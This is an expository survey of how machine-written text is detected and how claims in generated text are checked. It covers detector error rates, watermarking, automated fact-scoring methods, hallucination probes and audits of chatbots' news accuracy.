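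Running many detectors together catches more machine text but adds false positives. When Nakajima and Mizuno flagged an abstract if any of their 23 detectors did, they caught at least 98.6% of each model's rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false positives but misses any machine-written page that only one recognises. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), researchers ran two open detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, or 0.3%, close to the number expected if their mistakes were independent. Two independent tools that each wrongly flagged 5.5% of pages would also agree on about 0.3%.

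Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, a false-positive rate of 0.02%. If its results for Muse-Glimmer held for the 100,000 articles above, it would catch only 202 of the 1,000 machine-written ones and flag about 20 human ones. About 91% of its flags would be correct, the same share as for a tool with 99.9% accuracy. But one error in 5,000 is also compatible with a false-positive rate of 0.11%, which would lower that share to 65%.

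These results concern rewritten scientific abstracts, in which the findings and many of the terms came from people. They do not give Pangram's miss rate for news stories that a model wrote from scratch. They also depend on what counts as machine-written. Nakajima and Mizuno count it as a miss when a detector labels a rewrite as human. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) counts a human article as human even after a model has lightly polished it, so flagging one is an error. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) reports that even Pangram has a high false-positive rate under some definitions, and recommends building and testing detectors for a specific use.

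Labels for partly machine-written text add another source of error. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram very rarely gave their plain "AI" label to essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts.

### Writers whom detectors wrongly flag

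Several detectors treat predictable writing as a sign of a machine. They measure it by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Perplexity depends on the probability that a language model gives to each token in a text. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Language models and writers with a limited vocabulary both tend to produce text with low perplexity.

In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. As *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays as machine-written, but were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary in the American essays, the detectors flagged those more often too. This supports word choice as a cause of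 the false flags, though ChatGPT's editing may also have contributed.

The detectors in that test included OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The paper also notes that Turnitin, which sells a detector, later reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words. The bias also depends on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were less predictable on average than those by native speakers.

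In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 public detectors on documents that non-native speakers had sent to an English editing service. On documents from 2018 to 2022, the false-positive rate was 99.9% for a detector based on GLTR, 93.1% for OpenAI's RoBERTa detector and 0.0% for Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models. Human editing raised the rate for some detectors, such as LastDE+ (from 19.9% to 27.3%), and lowered it for others, such as MAGE (from 16.7% to 7.6%).

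The extreme rates are partly due to how the test was designed. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a 0-to-1 scale and flagged anything above 0.5, without adjusting that threshold for each tool. They also had no comparison group of native writers, so they could not measure bias against non-native ones. The change after editing is stronger evidence because the author and subject stayed the same, but one of the three researchers works for the editing company.

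Detectors can damage a writer's reputation or cost them work by wrongly flagging their text as machine-written. In *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, Johnston (2026) reports for the American broadcaster NPR that editors are screening submissions with imperfect detectors, and that some writers say editors have falsely accused them. Nakajima and Mizuno note that in 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one category of papers with a commercial detector and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review.

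### Watermarks

Instead of looking for accidental traces, a developer can plant a signal while the model writes. Google does this in its Gemini chatbot with SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe. The method leaves the model alone and changes only how the program draws each token:

1. The program combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a number called a seed.
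2. The seed determines a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary, with a separate set of scores for each round of a knockout tournament.
3. The program draws candidates according to the model's probabilities. A three-round tournament needs eight, and the same token can appear more than once.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. The one with the higher score in each pair goes through, and chance decides ties.
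5. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

Anyone with the key can recompute a text's scores and average them without running the language model. The average is about 0.5 for ordinary text and higher for watermarked text.

The made-up surnames from the Cincinnati example show how the signal arises. After top-k sampling, Smith had a probability of 40%, Wilson 24%, Miller 20% and Hicks 16%. Consider a tournament with one round and two candidates. If the candidates are different names, at least one has a score of 1 three times in four. If they are the same name, its score is 1 only half the time. The winner's average score is therefore

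0.75 − 0.25c

where c is the chance of drawing the same name twice. Here c is about 0.28, so the average is 0.68. Over 200 tokens with as much uncertainty as this surname, the text's average would be about five standard deviations above 0.5. When the model is certain of the next token, c is 1 and there is no signal. A famous speech recited from memory would carry almost no watermark.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which add more evidence per token. In a live test of nearly 20 million Gemini responses, user approval rates for responses with and without the watermark differed by 0.01%, which was not statistically significant.

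A watermark identifies only text from services that use it, so text without one may still be machine-written. Developers cannot easily enforce watermarking on models that people run themselves, such as GPT-2. Editing and paraphrasing weaken the signal, and deliberate evasion limits every kind of detector. Accuracy also depends on how the watermark is read, and *TextSeal* (2026) reports that one of SynthID-Text's scoring methods, which learns from examples, becomes much less accurate on text from outside its training domain.

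### Authorship and truth

Zellers and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors rely mainly on patterns of wording rather than on evidence for an article's claims. A perfect detector of machine-written text would let through the human-written propaganda in their test material, and it would flag the Heliograf reports in Gehrmann and colleagues' material, which a newspaper had published as ordinary news.

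Many fabrications are also too short for these tools to detect reliably. An invented quotation may be only 15 words long, while commercial detectors perform poorly on passages under 50 words. If a journalist's article included one false quotation from a chatbot, a detector could correctly judge that a person wrote nearly all of the article without identifying the quotation as machine-written.

Correctly identifying a text as machine-written does not show which of its claims are false. An accurate detector would flag both the Cincinnati story and a machine-written story that correctly named Rick Perry as Energy Secretary.

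## Methods for checking the claims in generated text

Claim verification means deciding whether the statements in a text are true or supported, whoever wrote it. A person can check the Cincinnati story by looking up the officials and offices it names, but developers want to compare models over thousands of answers, so researchers have automated the work in three ways. A program can compare each claim with outside sources, compare it with the model's other answers to the same question, or examine the model's internal activity as it generates the text.

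### FActScore and the share of supported claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. They scored each biography in three steps:

1. Annotators split the text into atomic claims, starting from a draft by InstructGPT, an OpenAI model.
2. Other annotators compared each claim with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant.
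3. The score was the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims.

Splitting sentences into claims matters because a sentence can be partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. A system's final score is the average over the biographies it wrote, so declining to write one does not lower its score.

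| System in 2023 | Claims per biography | Declined to answer | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 0.5% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 14.2% | 58.3% |
| Perplexity AI, which searched the web | 40.8 | 9.3% | 71.5% |

Developers have since replaced all three systems, so the scores are out of date. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people who appear most often in training text to 16% for those who appear least often, which fits the experiments on rare facts. Perplexity AI's citations did not indicate accuracy, since it gave them for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

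Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses a language model to classify each claim as true or false. The passages are essential: when ChatGPT checked InstructGPT's claims without them, the score was 82.1%, compared with 42.5% from human checkers. With the passages, it was 47.6%.

Min and colleagues report that their estimates came within 2 percentage points of the human scores. They were comparing average scores, in which wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. A program that labelled every claim at random would give ChatGPT 50%, 8.3 points from the human score, but would be useless for deciding whether any particular claim was true. The most accurate version of automatic FActScore also differed from system to system, and identifying it required the human labels. The method is therefore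 better suited to ranking models than to checking an article before publication.

### SAFE and VeriScore

Wikipedia covers few of the details in a news story. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) checks claims against the web instead. A language model splits an answer into claims and rewrites each one to make sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name. It then drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), SAFE runs up to five rounds of Google searches on each remaining claim before giving a verdict.

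*MAD-Fact* (2025) recounts that SAFE agreed with paid human raters on 72% of claims and was right in 76 of a sample of 100 disagreements. If that sample was typical, the raters were wrong on about a fifth of all claims (0.28 × 0.76), which makes agreement with such raters a weak test of any checker.

VeriScore, a later method, extracts only checkable claims, skipping opinions, metaphors and hypothetical statements. It is still used with newer models. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5 as the judge.

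All these searches are slow and expensive. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes FaStFact, which saves time by skipping the search when the checking model is already confident about a claim. This is risky because the model may confidently accept a widely believed falsehood.

### How the procedure changes the score

The same text can get different scores depending on how a program splits it into claims. For example, GPT-2's phrase "Tom Hicks, the U.S. Energy Secretary" scores 0% if the program extracts only the claim that Hicks held the office, but 50% if it also extracts the claim that the United States has an Energy Secretary. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that several splitting methods gave different FActScores to the same set of biographies. One method also introduced errors, since the original text supported only 86% of the claims it produced.

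Checking a claim without splitting it can cause problems too. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a scientific claim with two true parts and one false part. Strong evidence for the true parts hid the error until the program judged each part separately.

Vague or repeated claims raise the score without adding information. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden that only said "Biden is a human" ten times would earn a perfect score, and proposes counting only claims that are informative and don't repeat each other.

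Newer scores try to prevent this by rewarding detail as well as accuracy. If an answer makes T claims, sources support S of them, and K is the number of supported claims that a good answer should contain, VeriScore computes

precision = S/T

recall = min(1, S/K)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The next table applies the formula to two made-up answers.

| Answer | Unsupported claims | Score with K = 20 | Score with K = 5 |
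|---|---|---|---|
| 5 claims, all supported | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 30 claims, 20 supported | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With K at 20, an answer with ten unsupported claims scores twice as high as one with none. That may be a reasonable way to measure usefulness, but it is a poor measure of fabrication. Lowering K to 5 reverses the ranking of the same two answers.

The choice of K affects the results. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one model with five published methods for making models more factual and compared the results on common tests, with K at 20 or 19 for long answers. With two exceptions on long answers, no method significantly improved on the original model. The value of K, the source of evidence and the choice of judge each changed the results more than any method did.

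Amatya and colleagues also found that FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore give credit for supported claims that are irrelevant to the question. Removing these claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for the models that wrote long answers. One training method had rewarded any supported claim, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained irrelevant claims. The human version of FActScore avoids this problem because irrelevant claims stay in the total and lower the system's score.

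Missing sources push the score the other way, by making true claims look invented. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity AI's unsupported claims. Seven were details that the relevant Wikipedia pages did not mention but presumably would have if they were true. Annotators had mislabeled another three. One of these was the correct claim that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*, which appears on the newspaper's Wikipedia page but not on Arbore's. Web search provides more evidence, but the snippets on a results page can be too short to check a claim against, so FaStFact uses longer extracts from the pages.

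### Why quotations need their own check

A program that checks whether a source supports a claim will accept a claim worded differently from the source. This is right for a date of birth but wrong for a quotation, which should give the speaker's exact words. Suppose a councillor told a reporter that the budget worried her, and a model wrote that she called it "a disaster for every family in this town". The program might accept the invented quotation because the speaker, the subject and the general opinion all match.

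Searching for the exact words would catch an invented quotation, but not a real one with the wrong speaker, such as the John Adams sentence that GPT-2 attributed to Thomas Jefferson. A complete check must also confirm the speaker and occasion in the earliest available source.

Generated text can also repeat a quotation without naming the speaker. Perplexity AI stated as fact that Chadwick Boseman's achievements "will surely prove to be as heroic" as his characters'. It had copied the line from Boseman's Wikipedia page, which quotes it as the opinion of the *Guardian* writer Steve Rose.

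If a search finds nothing, only a recording, a transcript or the speaker can settle whether the person said the words.

### Comparing a model's answers with each other

Some methods need no outside source. They assume that a model will usually repeat a fact it has learned, while details it invents will change each time.

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. For each one, they generated 20 more passages from the same prompt at a temperature of 1. In the most accurate version of their method, they then asked ChatGPT whether each new passage supported each sentence of the original. A sentence's score is the share of "no" answers, so a sentence with 15 "no" answers out of 20 scores 0.75.

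Annotators had found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Manakul and colleagues measured how well each method ranked false sentences ahead of accurate ones, on a scale where guessing scores 73 and a perfect ranking scores 100. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, compared with 87.5 for the best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. On a harder test, finding seriously wrong sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, guessing scored 29.7 and SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2. The score rose to 65.3 when ChatGPT instead compared the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, so even a short reliable source was more useful than 20 further samples.

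Semantic entropy uses the same idea for answers to questions. Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities spreads, and "semantic" means that the method counts meanings rather than wordings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives the procedure:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so that "Perry" and "It was Rick Perry" count as one answer.
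3. Take the share p of answers in each group and compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p.

Suppose someone asks a model five times who was US Energy Secretary in February 2019.

| Five answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Five different officials | −5 × 0.2 ln 0.2 = ln 5 | 1.61 |
| Rick Perry four times, Tom Hicks once | −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Tom Hicks four times, Rick Perry once | −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 | 0.50 |
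| Rick Perry five times | −1 ln 1 | 0 |
| Tom Hicks five times | −1 ln 1 | 0 |

A method that compares a model's answers to the same question correctly treats five different names as a warning. But it gives the same result for five identical wrong answers as for five right ones, because it doesn't check them against any outside source.

The 2024 tests covered 30 combinations of models and question sets. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a method rates a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a separate answer. Grouping by meaning can go wrong, as when the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and flagged a correct date.

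A long text needs an extra step, because a model asked for the same biography twice may cover different parts of the person's life. For biographies by GPT-4, the researchers split the text into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. For the Cincinnati story, the same procedure would produce questions such as who the Energy Secretary was.

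### Falsehoods that a model repeats

Repeated errors are common enough to matter. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer. On two sets of short questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. Scores below 0.5 mean the method tended to rate these errors as safer than correct answers. This makes sense because correct answers sometimes vary a little between samples, while self-consistent errors, by definition, do not.

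As models got larger, errors that varied from one answer to the next became much rarer, while errors that were repeated across answers stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Methods that compare answers would then miss a growing share of the remaining errors. However, the experiments used a temperature of 0.5, and some of the repeated errors might have varied at a higher temperature.

Different models seldom make the same mistake. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave that answer too in only 9.6% of cases. Asking a second model is therefore a better check than asking the first one again. It would work less well for misconceptions common on the web, which both models may have learned.

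Rephrasing the question is another way to expose guessing. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) found that changing the prompt produced inconsistent results on more than half of some benchmarks, including the medical test Med-HALT. The paper concludes that existing detectors measure consistency rather than correctness.

Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2026, after testing 14 methods on two open models. When the models could say "I don't know", the seven methods that estimate uncertainty missed 50.4% of the errors that persisted under every phrasing and 35.9% of those that some rephrasing corrected. Their average score was highest, at 0.57, when the model expressed uncertainty, compared with 0.42 for both kinds of confident error. Kim and colleagues argue that such detectors mostly detect admitted uncertainty rather than hallucination.

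The evidence for that argument is weaker than the numbers make it look. A case counted as uncertain if the model never answered correctly and expressed uncertainty under at least one phrasing or instruction. The answer the detector scored could therefore have been a confident error, in which case a high score was right. Persistent errors also made up only 4% of the wrong answers in that test, and results varied widely between methods.

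### Probes that flag invented names, dates and citations

Kim and colleagues found that methods that read a model's internal activity detected persistent errors better than other uncertainty methods. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect errors from this activity at each token as the model writes. These probes learn directly from labels for true and false details, unlike the features for known and unknown names, which respond to familiarity.

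To create the labels, Obeso and colleagues asked several open models for long answers with many specific details, including biographies, descriptions of court cases and research summaries with references. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates, figures and citations, searched the web for each one, and labelled it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Items with either of the last two labels counted as hallucinated.

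For each token, the probe takes the hidden state h from a layer near the end of the model and computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A name's score is the highest p among its tokens. This suits errors such as a wrong birth year, where only the last digits may be false. A more powerful version also trains small additions to the model's own layers, known as LoRA adapters. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

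| Method | AUROC, long answers | Hallucinated details caught with 10% false alarms, long answers | AUROC, trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the tokens | 0.71 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

The probes' advantage is largest on long answers, which are more like news stories than trivia answers are. Asking a model whether one of its own sentences contained a hallucination worked much worse on long answers, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.68.

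The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because Claude labelted both the training and the test answers. A probe could score higher by learning to reproduce Claude's labelling patterns, including its mistakes, while semantic entropy could not. Obeso and colleagues tested Claude's labelling by inserting 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia text. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them.

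Even the best probe is not accurate enough to use alone. In a text with 100 specific details, 20 of which were invented, it would catch about 14 of the invented details and also flag 8 real ones. In another test, the model stopped and declined to answer whenever a probe's score passed a threshold. Cutting errors by a useful amount also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

A probe aimed at names and dates is also poorly suited to detecting false relations between real things, as when GPT-2's output described Research Triangle Park as part of the University of Cincinnati. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limit, although Claude sometimes labelled a whole phrase when no single name was wrong. Probes are also worse at detecting errors that a model repeats consistently. When Tan and colleagues trained probes on one set of questions and tested them on another, the AUROC was 0.86 to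 0.92 for varying errors and 0.69 to 0.79 for self-consistent ones. Adding a probe on a second model raised the range for self-consistent errors to 0.79 to 0.88.

A probe can be used on text written by a different model from the one it is attached to. When one model processed another's answers, its probe's AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. So the signal comes largely from what a model can compute using the text and its own stored knowledge, rather than from an internal trace found only in the model that made the claim up. An outsider could therefore check text from a closed commercial model by running it through an open model with a probe.

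### Can a language model judge the truth of a claim?

Each of these methods uses a language model as a judge, whether to compare claims with evidence, group answers by meaning or label training data. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (October 2026), Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-6-sol and five cheaper models that only choose between fixed verdicts. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated answers flagged and the share of other answers passed. Guessing scores 50%.

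gpt-6-sol scored about 82% on factual errors. The judges received no documents for this part of the test and had to rely on their training, so a search-based checker might do better. GPT-4o planted many of the errors, and these may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

A more revealing result comes from answers that the judges could compare with a supplied source. The cheap model pplx and gpt-6-sol both scored 82.7%, but they made opposite mistakes. pplx missed 31.5% of the answers with unsupported content and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the others. gpt-6-sol missed only 5.9% but wrongly flagged 28.8%. If a share π of answers contain unsupported content, and the judge flags a share s of those and a share f of the rest, then

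measured rate = πs + (1 − π)f

| True share with unsupported content | Rate measured by gpt-6-sol | Rate measured by pplx |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 4% |
| 10% | 35% | 10% |
| 40% | 55% | 29% |

As with detectors of machine-written text, most flags are false alarms when the problem is rare. If a developer cut the true rate from 10% to 2%, the rate measured by gpt-6-sol would fall only from 35% to 30%. pplx would be almost right at a true rate of 10%, because its false alarms and misses happen to roughly cancel out, but it would underestimate a true rate of 40% by more than a quarter.

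The judge's confidence does not reliably identify its mistakes. gpt-6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its decisions, and those decisions contained 69% of its errors. Having a person review only the decisions below 90% confidence would therefore miss most of the errors.

If people check a sample of the judge's decisions, they can estimate s and f and correct the measured rate:

π = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

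With gpt-6-sol's error rates, a measured rate of 35.3% implies a true rate of 10%. If f were 25% instead of 28.8%, the same measurement would imply a true rate of 15%. The judges' error rates varied considerably between datasets, so the sample has to come from the same kind of text as the answers under study.

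## Audits of deployed chatbots and machine-written news

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest audits of chatbots' news answers with the BBC. The 271 journalists who graded the answers found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. That figure includes missing links, altered quotations, false facts, absent context and opinions presented as fact, so it is not a rate of fabrication.

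### How the broadcasters ran the audit

For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. All four assistants could search the web. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers did not pick them for difficulty. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

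The journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They called a factual error significant if it could materially mislead a reader, and minor otherwise.

The graders worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were using, and those organisations cited the results when they asked for regulation and more control over their content. Hiding the assistants' names makes the comparison fairer, but strict grading could still affect the overall figure. Project teams rechecked every significant problem that a grader reported, which would remove false alarms but would not find errors the graders had missed.

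The total also depends heavily on the choice of questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

### Sourcing errors, wrong quotations and false facts

The percentages below come from the counts that the EBU and BBC published for each assistant. The last column covers only the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation.

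| Assistant | Significant sourcing problem | Significant factual error | Significant problem with a quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24% | 20% | 11% |
| Copilot | 15% | 18% | 4% |
| Gemini | 72% | 14% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 16% | 11% |
| All four | 31% | 17% | 12% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result, with a significant problem of some kind in 76% of its answers, yet it had the lowest rate of significant factual errors. Its total was high because of sourcing problems, which even a true answer can have, for example if it has no links or links to a page that does not contain the claim. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and also judged all of them bad at citing news.

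Many of the factual errors came from outdated information rather than invention. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. Copilot also reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. In other cases the assistant misread a current page. Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items", while the White House page it cited described the tariffs as a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking.

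In its press release, the EBU (2025) grouped "hallucinated details and outdated information" together under accuracy, so readers can't tell from the published counts how many of the 17% were fabrications. The 17% also excludes minor inaccuracies, which the journalists found in another 31% of answers and which may include invented details.

The quotation results come closer to measuring fabrication. Of the 1,053 answers with quotations, the journalists found a significant problem in 128, a smaller one in another 291, and no problem in 55%. They were unsure about the rest.

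Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham contained several wrong quotations. Sharon Graham, the head of the Unite union, had said that its members could not afford "savage pay cuts". Perplexity quoted her as saying "drastic pay reductions", although the BBC article it cited had the original wording. The same answer attributed a quotation to a city council spokesperson that the BBC's journalists could not find anywhere.

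ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake that GPT-2 made with Thomas Jefferson. It credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the speaker was Yulia Svyrydenko, a Ukrainian minister. ChatGPT had retrieved and cited a page that attributed the quote to her.

ChatGPT also misquoted Justin Trudeau as denouncing a "stupid trade war". He had said "It's a very stupid thing to do", and several news outlets had reported that he called the trade war stupid. ChatGPT seems to have turned their paraphrase into a quotation.

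### Whether assistants have improved since

The Decoder reported that the BBC had run a smaller audit in December 2024, in which 45 of its journalists graded answers to 100 news questions. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% (of 362) in the first audit to 37% (of 237) in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain that drop, but it could explain the fall in significant accuracy problems from 31% to 25%. The questions also changed, and the BBC tested paid versions of three of the assistants in the first audit but free versions in the second.

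When the EBU called for rules on AI-generated news in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 audit. Developers had replaced most of the models it tested by then, so its 45% figure mostly describes products that people no longer use.

In August, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published the results of asking models about false claims and faked content then circulating online. It recorded 39 major errors in five months from a group that included Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. The models made some of these errors after Full Fact had published its own article on the claim, when a correct answer was already online.

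The figure of 39 is a count, not a rate, and it came from questions about claims that had already misled people. Full Fact also queried the models through an API, the connection software developers use, so the answers may differ from those in the public apps.

Full Fact has since started a regular benchmark, and its first report is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. According to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, the charity tested five models for ten weeks and found persistent failures on civic facts that change over time. The report's title suggests that an answer can be wrong one day and right the next, so a test's result may depend on the day it is run.

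Chatbots did better in another test from August 2026. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran or Russia had promoted since December 2025. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes one of them. Russia had shelled a monastery in Kyiv, pro-Kremlin accounts had blamed Ukraine, and the question was why Ukraine had bombed it. All the chatbots caught the falsehood.

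Overall, the six chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and were less likely than the four search engines to spread them uncritically. Huo, who reported the story for NPR, found that the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. The chatbots' results on false premises are encouraging, but these premises had been in the news and fact-checkers had written about them. A model that searches the web will find much less about an obscure invention such as the theft in Cincinnati.

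### Newer models and supplied documents

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Answering questions about the news is a different task, because the person asking usually wants an answer assembled from several documents.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six newer models on such a task. The models had to answer 41 finance questions, three times each, from a folder of invented memos, minutes and reports. In one condition the folder held only the documents that contained the answer, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones. Some models used up their search budget and had to answer anyway. The last column excludes those forced answers.

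| Model | Wrong, relevant documents only | Wrong, full folder | Wrong without being forced, full folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 17.1% | 21.1% | 9.8% |
| Fable 5 | 10.6% | 22.1% | 5.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 10.6% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 13.0% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.8% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 17.1% | 26.0% | 25.2% |

Every model made more mistakes with the full folder, so having to find the right passage affects accuracy even when the passage is certainly there. The ranking depends on how answers are scored. Fable 5 looks clearly best in the last column, but GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6-sol gave slightly fewer wrong answers in total.

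A program marked the answers, and when Sánchez had people review them, several of the conclusions turned out to depend on the program's marking. Two of the 41 questions were defective. The errors were mostly wrong answers about funds and contracts, so the test doesn't measure how often these models invent things about people. Sánchez also describes one case from actual use in which Fable 5 combined accurate tables of figures with made-up explanations.

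### Why the rates cannot be compared

The same set of answers can show improvement or decline, depending on whether declining to answer counts as a failure. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the news 35% of the time in August 2025. They declined none of the prompts that month, compared with 31% a year earlier. NewsGuard also gave a broader failure rate that includes declined prompts. The 18% and 26% in the table are calculated from its figures.

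| Measure | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated it or declined | 49% | 35% |
| Repeated it, as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

Chatbots got much worse by the first measure but better by the third. The first is more useful to a reader who wants to avoid falsehoods, while the third might be more useful to one who wants false claims corrected. The last row shows that the chatbots also became less accurate when they did answer. The earlier models had probably declined many of the questions they would have got wrong.

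NewsGuard's rates measure how often chatbots repeat existing false claims, not how often they invent new ones. A model could score perfectly on this test and still fabricate people, such as a nonexistent Energy Secretary.

The results for individual chatbots are also imprecise. The August 2025 rates that The Decoder lists run from 10% for Claude to 56.67% for Inflection's chatbot, and all are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each chatbot was scored on 30 answers. With 30 answers, ChatGPT's 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 58%. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28% for January 2026, but that audit covered 11 chatbots and used a new set of ten false claims.

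| Test and date of answers | Questions | Who graded | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, December 2024 | 100 on current news | 45 BBC journalists | Any significant problem | 51% |
| EBU and BBC, May–June 2025 | 30 common searches | 271 journalists | Significant factual error | 17% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in circulation | NewsGuard | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 false claims in circulation | NewsGuard | Repeating the claim | over 28% |
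| Sánchez, September 2026 | 41 on invented documents, full folder | A program | Any wrong answer | 20–33% |

The rates in the last column can't be read as a trend, because the questions, graders and definitions differ from row to row. They also don't apply to the questions people ask in general. Estimating a rate for those would require a random sample of real conversations, which only the companies running the chatbots have.

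### Machine-written text in newspapers

Newspapers also publish machine-written news. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, the 2025 study that compared GPTZero with Pangram, used Pangram to check about 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online that summer. Pangram labelled about 9% of the articles as wholly or partly machine-written, and the share was higher at small local papers.

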